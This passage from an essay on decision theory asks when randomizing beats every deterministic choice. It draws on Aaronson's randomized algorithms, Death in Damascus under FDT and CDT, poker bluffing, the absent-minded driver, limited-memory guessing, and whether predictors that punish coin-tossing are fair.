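Replying in the comments, Aaronson agreed that, by the averaging argument, randomness never helps if you know how likely each input is. But programmers usually don't know those probabilities. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 250 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and a program has to find out which. A deterministic program may have to read 251 bits, because anyone who knows the program can put zeros wherever it looks first. A program that reads positions at random finds a one after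 four tries on average, whatever the string.

One reader objected that Aaronson was judging the deterministic program by its worst case and the random one by its average. But Aaronson averages only over the program's own coin tosses, so the figure of four holds for each string. Averaging over strings would require guessing which strings are likely. Aaronson also pointed out that the program can generate its bits after the string is fixed. I think this is the best answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because we then only have to assume that the adversary can't foresee a future toss, and we need no special rule about what it can read.

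Other readers argued that randomness can help even when nobody is hostile. Simple versions of the sorting program quicksort are slowest on lists that are already in order, and such lists are common. More generally, the worst input for a simple program has a short description ("whatever is worst for this program"), so it may turn up more often than a typical input of the same length. In another reader's example, you and a copy of yourself each pick A or B, and you both win only if you pick differently. Neither of you wants to outwit the other, but if you don't randomize, you both make the same choice and lose. If you each toss your own coin, you win half the time.

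*Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal* describes a puzzle in which the hidden bits do more than limit losses. An opponent called ROB picks two different numbers, an arbiter gives you one at random, and you have to say whether it is the larger. A deterministic rule labels every number "larger" or "smaller". Among any three numbers, at least two get the same label, so if ROB knows your rule, he can pick those two and you will be right exactly 50% of the time.

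You could instead draw a random threshold from a bell curve and say "larger" if your number is above it. If the threshold falls between ROB's two numbers, you are always right, and otherwise you are right half the time. So you beat 50% whatever numbers he picks, though perhaps not by much. This guarantee also fails Yudkowsky's test, because if ROB knew the threshold, he would put both numbers on the same side of it.

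### Withholding the coin is a stipulation too

If the man's 5 is an artifact of assuming that Death can't predict the coin, the 0 he gets without a coin may equally be an artifact of assuming that Death can predict him. Yudkowsky and Soares set their version of Death in Damascus in a deterministic world, where Death predicts people perfectly from a detailed observation of the past. Their follower of FDT sees that she can't escape, so she stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the journey. But the coin that their follower of CDT refuses to buy is "truly random", and a deterministic world can't contain such a coin.

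So FDT recommends a pure choice in one version and flipping a coin in the other. Its principle is to pick the policy that does best given how the predictor responds to it. This principle implies randomizing when the agent can use a source of chance that the predictor can't foresee.

Real predictors have limits of this kind. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) gives examples from poker, where weaker players often feel that a stronger one always knows whether they are bluffing. If the stronger player is following their reasoning, they can protect themselves by bluffing at random. Randomizing doesn't help if the stronger player has spotted a "tell", a mannerism that gives away a bluff. The professional Annie Duke found that whenever she changed her play against Erik Seidel, he adapted faster. She switched to a strategy that minimized her maximum loss, and won.

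But poker also shows that a player may not need a coin. Zollman simplifies a game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. The responder's card, a number *y* between 0 and 1, lies face up. The bettor's card, *x*, is hidden and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each player puts in $1, and the bettor may then bet $2 more. The responder must match that bet or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

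The bettor should always bet with the higher card, and bluff just often enough to leave the responder indifferent between calling and folding. Calling risks $2 to win $4, so a third of all bets should be bluffs. If *y* is 0.6, the bettor holds the higher card 40% of the time and should bluff another 20% of the time. He could bluff at random on a third of his losing hands. He could also bluff whenever *x* is below 0.2, a deterministic rule that leaves the responder just as uncertain because the deal already makes *x* random.

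John Harsanyi later proved something similar for a wide range of games. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows, everyone can take a definite best action and still look random to everyone else.

Zollman concludes that the coin helps the man in Damascus because it makes him unpredictable to Death, not because it leaves him unsure where he will go. If he could go straight to Aleppo without Death foreseeing it, he would have no use for a coin. This seems right, but it gives him no alternative to the coin. The bettor can act on a card his opponent can't see, but Death can foresee every reason the man might act on. He therefore needs to decide by something other than his reasons, and a coin is the obvious candidate.

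### When a mixture beats all its parts

In other cases, a mixture is strictly better than every pure choice, and each of these cases violates an assumption of the averaging argument. The first three examples below come from Zollman, with payoffs added here to the first, and the fourth comes from Icard.

| The agent | Best pure choice | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each option by its least favourable probabilities | 0.32 | 0.50 |
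| Gives extra weight to chances of doing well | 1.80 | 2.42 |
| Can't remember whether she has passed this way before | 1 | 1.125 |
| Guesses between two hypotheses with one bit of memory | 50% right | 77% right |

In the first case, a traveller thinks the chance of a delay is somewhere between 20% and 70%. A short layover is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, while a long layover is worth 0.2 without a delay and 0.8 with one. The lowest expected value is 0.30 for the short layover (at a 70% chance of delay) and 0.32 for the long one (at 20%). If she books the short layover with probability 3/8 and the long one otherwise, her expected value is 0.50 whatever the chance of a delay.

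The second agent follows a theory of Lara Buchak's, which lets people transform probabilities before using them. This agent treats a probability *p* of doing better by at least a certain amount as if it were √*p*. She can choose between two gambles. The first loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins 2, and the second wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 2. She most prefers to randomize, taking the first gamble with a probability of about 52%.

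Zollman has a general objection to such preferences. If you think a mixture is better than one of its parts, you will be disappointed when the coin selects that part and will want to toss again. The traveller whose coin selects the short layover is down to 0.30 and wishes she had booked the long one. The man in Damascus can escape this objection as long as Death can't revise its forecast, because the result of the toss is then no evidence about where Death is and can't disappoint him. Zollman notes that the man would want another coin only if Death could go on reading his mind after the toss.

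The third case is the absent-minded driver, due to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A professor should turn just after the second of two identical barns, but when she sees a barn she can't recall whether she has already passed one. Turning at the second is worth 3, turning at the first 0, and never turning 1. Her only pure plans are to turn whenever she sees a barn, for 0, or never to turn, for 1. If she turns with probability ¼ at each barn, she expects

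¾ × ¼ × 3 + ¾ × ¾ × 1 = 1.125.

Tossing a coin at each barn lets her pass the first and turn at the second, which neither pure plan can do. A single toss before she leaves wouldn't help, because it could only pick one of those two bad plans.

Zollman doubts that she will stick to this plan. When she sees a barn, the chance that it is the second is 3/7, so turning is worth 9/7, which is more than the plan's value at the office, 9/8. But the comparison should use the plan's value at a barn, which is 4/7 × 9/8 + 3/7 × 3/2 = 9/7. She therefore gains nothing by turning for certain at this barn, provided she expects to follow the plan at the other.

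Icard shows that randomizing is useful in many more cases when memory is limited. In the table's last row, a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with each equally likely, and an agent with only two mental states has to guess which. The best deterministic method is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. It is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then a tail has almost certainly appeared whichever bias the coin has. An agent that switches back to 99% with a probability of about 3% at each later head stays right about 77% of the time.

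Pigeons may do something similar. In a 1993 experiment by Armando Machado that Icard describes, pigeons pecked at two keys and got more food the more evenly they produced every sequence of a given length. For sequences of one peck, they learned to alternate, and for two, they learned left, left, right, right. For three, the shortest pattern that works is eight pecks long. None of the pigeons learned it, and almost all ended up pecking in sequences that passed statistical tests for randomness.

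Icard accepts two reasons to randomize, limited memory and having to act before you can work out anything better. He puts most contests with clever opponents under the second. The man in Damascus doesn't fit either reason well. He has perfect recall and as much time as he likes, and further thought won't lead him to a better pure choice, because Death has foreseen his conclusion. He seems to have a third reason to toss a coin, which is that the forecast depends on how he decides.

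### Are odds something the agent does?

If predictors are allowed to respond to how the man decides, they can also punish him for using a coin. His defenders would like to call that unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent is right about her situation and nothing except her "behavior in the dilemma at hand" affects the outcome. By this definition, a predictor in a fair problem can respond to what people will do, but not to the theory they follow.

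The verdict on a predictor that punishes the man for the odds he sets depends on whether his behaviour includes setting those odds or is only the city he reaches.

| Predictor | Value of a fair coin | Fair on the narrow reading? | Fair on the wide reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees how the coin will land | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the odds and waits in the likelier city | 5 | No | Yes |
| Finds anyone who randomizes, wherever he is | 0 | No | Yes |

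On the narrow reading, the third predictor is unfair, because two men in Aleppo can meet different fates depending on how they chose it. The second predictor, which the coin defeats, is unfair for the same reason. If a man's expected payoff depends only on the city he reaches, each city has a single value, and the averaging argument shows that tossing a coin can't do better than choosing the better city. So in a one-off choice like his, randomizing can be strictly better only in problems that are unfair on the narrow reading.

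The wide reading lets you win by flipping a coin, but it also lets predictors punish you for it. Nozick's clause is then fair, even if Neal is right that nothing motivates it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to lean toward this reading when they write that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care why you take one box, "so long as you one-box predictably", since how predictable you are depends on your odds of taking one box.

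A compromise would let payoffs depend on the final act and the forecast, but not directly on the odds. This rule permits the second predictor and seems to exclude the third. But Death could satisfy it by writing both cities in its book whenever it foresaw a coin toss, and sending someone to each. Anyone who counts tossing the coin as an option when the payoff is 5 should still count it as one when the payoff is 0.

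A predictor that looks only at actions can still seem unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, their follower of FDT, would act. Fiona always loses, while a follower of another theory may win. They suggest comparing her score with the score that Carl, their follower of CDT, gets in a game built around a copy of Carl, but say they don't know how to translate games between agents in general. The predictor that diagonalizes against the man's odds doesn't have this bias, because it gives everyone 0.

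### What a better score shows

The argument for the coin is that people who toss it average 5, while people who pick a city get 0. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, warns against choosing a decision theory by comparing scores, because for almost any two theories, each does better than the other on some problems.

In his example, a fair coin lands where Chooser can see it and a Demon can't. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and the Demon, who has predicted Chooser's plan for heads and for tails, guesses how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs are:

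| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, followers of every theory say "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says "Down", the Demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails, so she will get 44. If she says "Up", the Demon will have foreseen that she always says "Up", so it will learn nothing and guess at random, and she will get 34 on average. So she says "Down", and averages 42 over the whole game. Followers of J. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT say "Up" after tails too, so the Demon learns nothing from what they say, and they average 127.

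Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. If the 400 payoff were any positive number below 60, EDT would have the higher average, although neither theory would change its advice. Which theory has the higher average therefore depends on a payoff that isn't part of the only choice on which they differ.

Neither theory recommends the best policy if the Demon can also predict the odds Chooser randomizes with. Suppose Chooser always says "Up" after tails, but says "Down" 1% of the time after heads. When the Demon hears "Up", tails is slightly more likely than heads, so it guesses tails. Chooser then gets 400 after 99% of heads and 28 after tails. Her average is 212, which is 85 more than under Gallow's policy, but she sometimes has to say "Down" and take 0 when she could have had at least 40.

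Weatherson's warning is about theories that judge each choice by its consequences from that point on, as EDT and most versions of CDT do. He exempts theories like the one Soares and Levinstein defend, on which the right choice is the one it would have been best to be disposed to make. Those theories are designed to achieve a better average. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best in every problem, and claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. They don't say whether the probabilities an agent randomizes with count as behaviour, so their claim doesn't settle whether a problem is fair when the predictor punishes randomizing.
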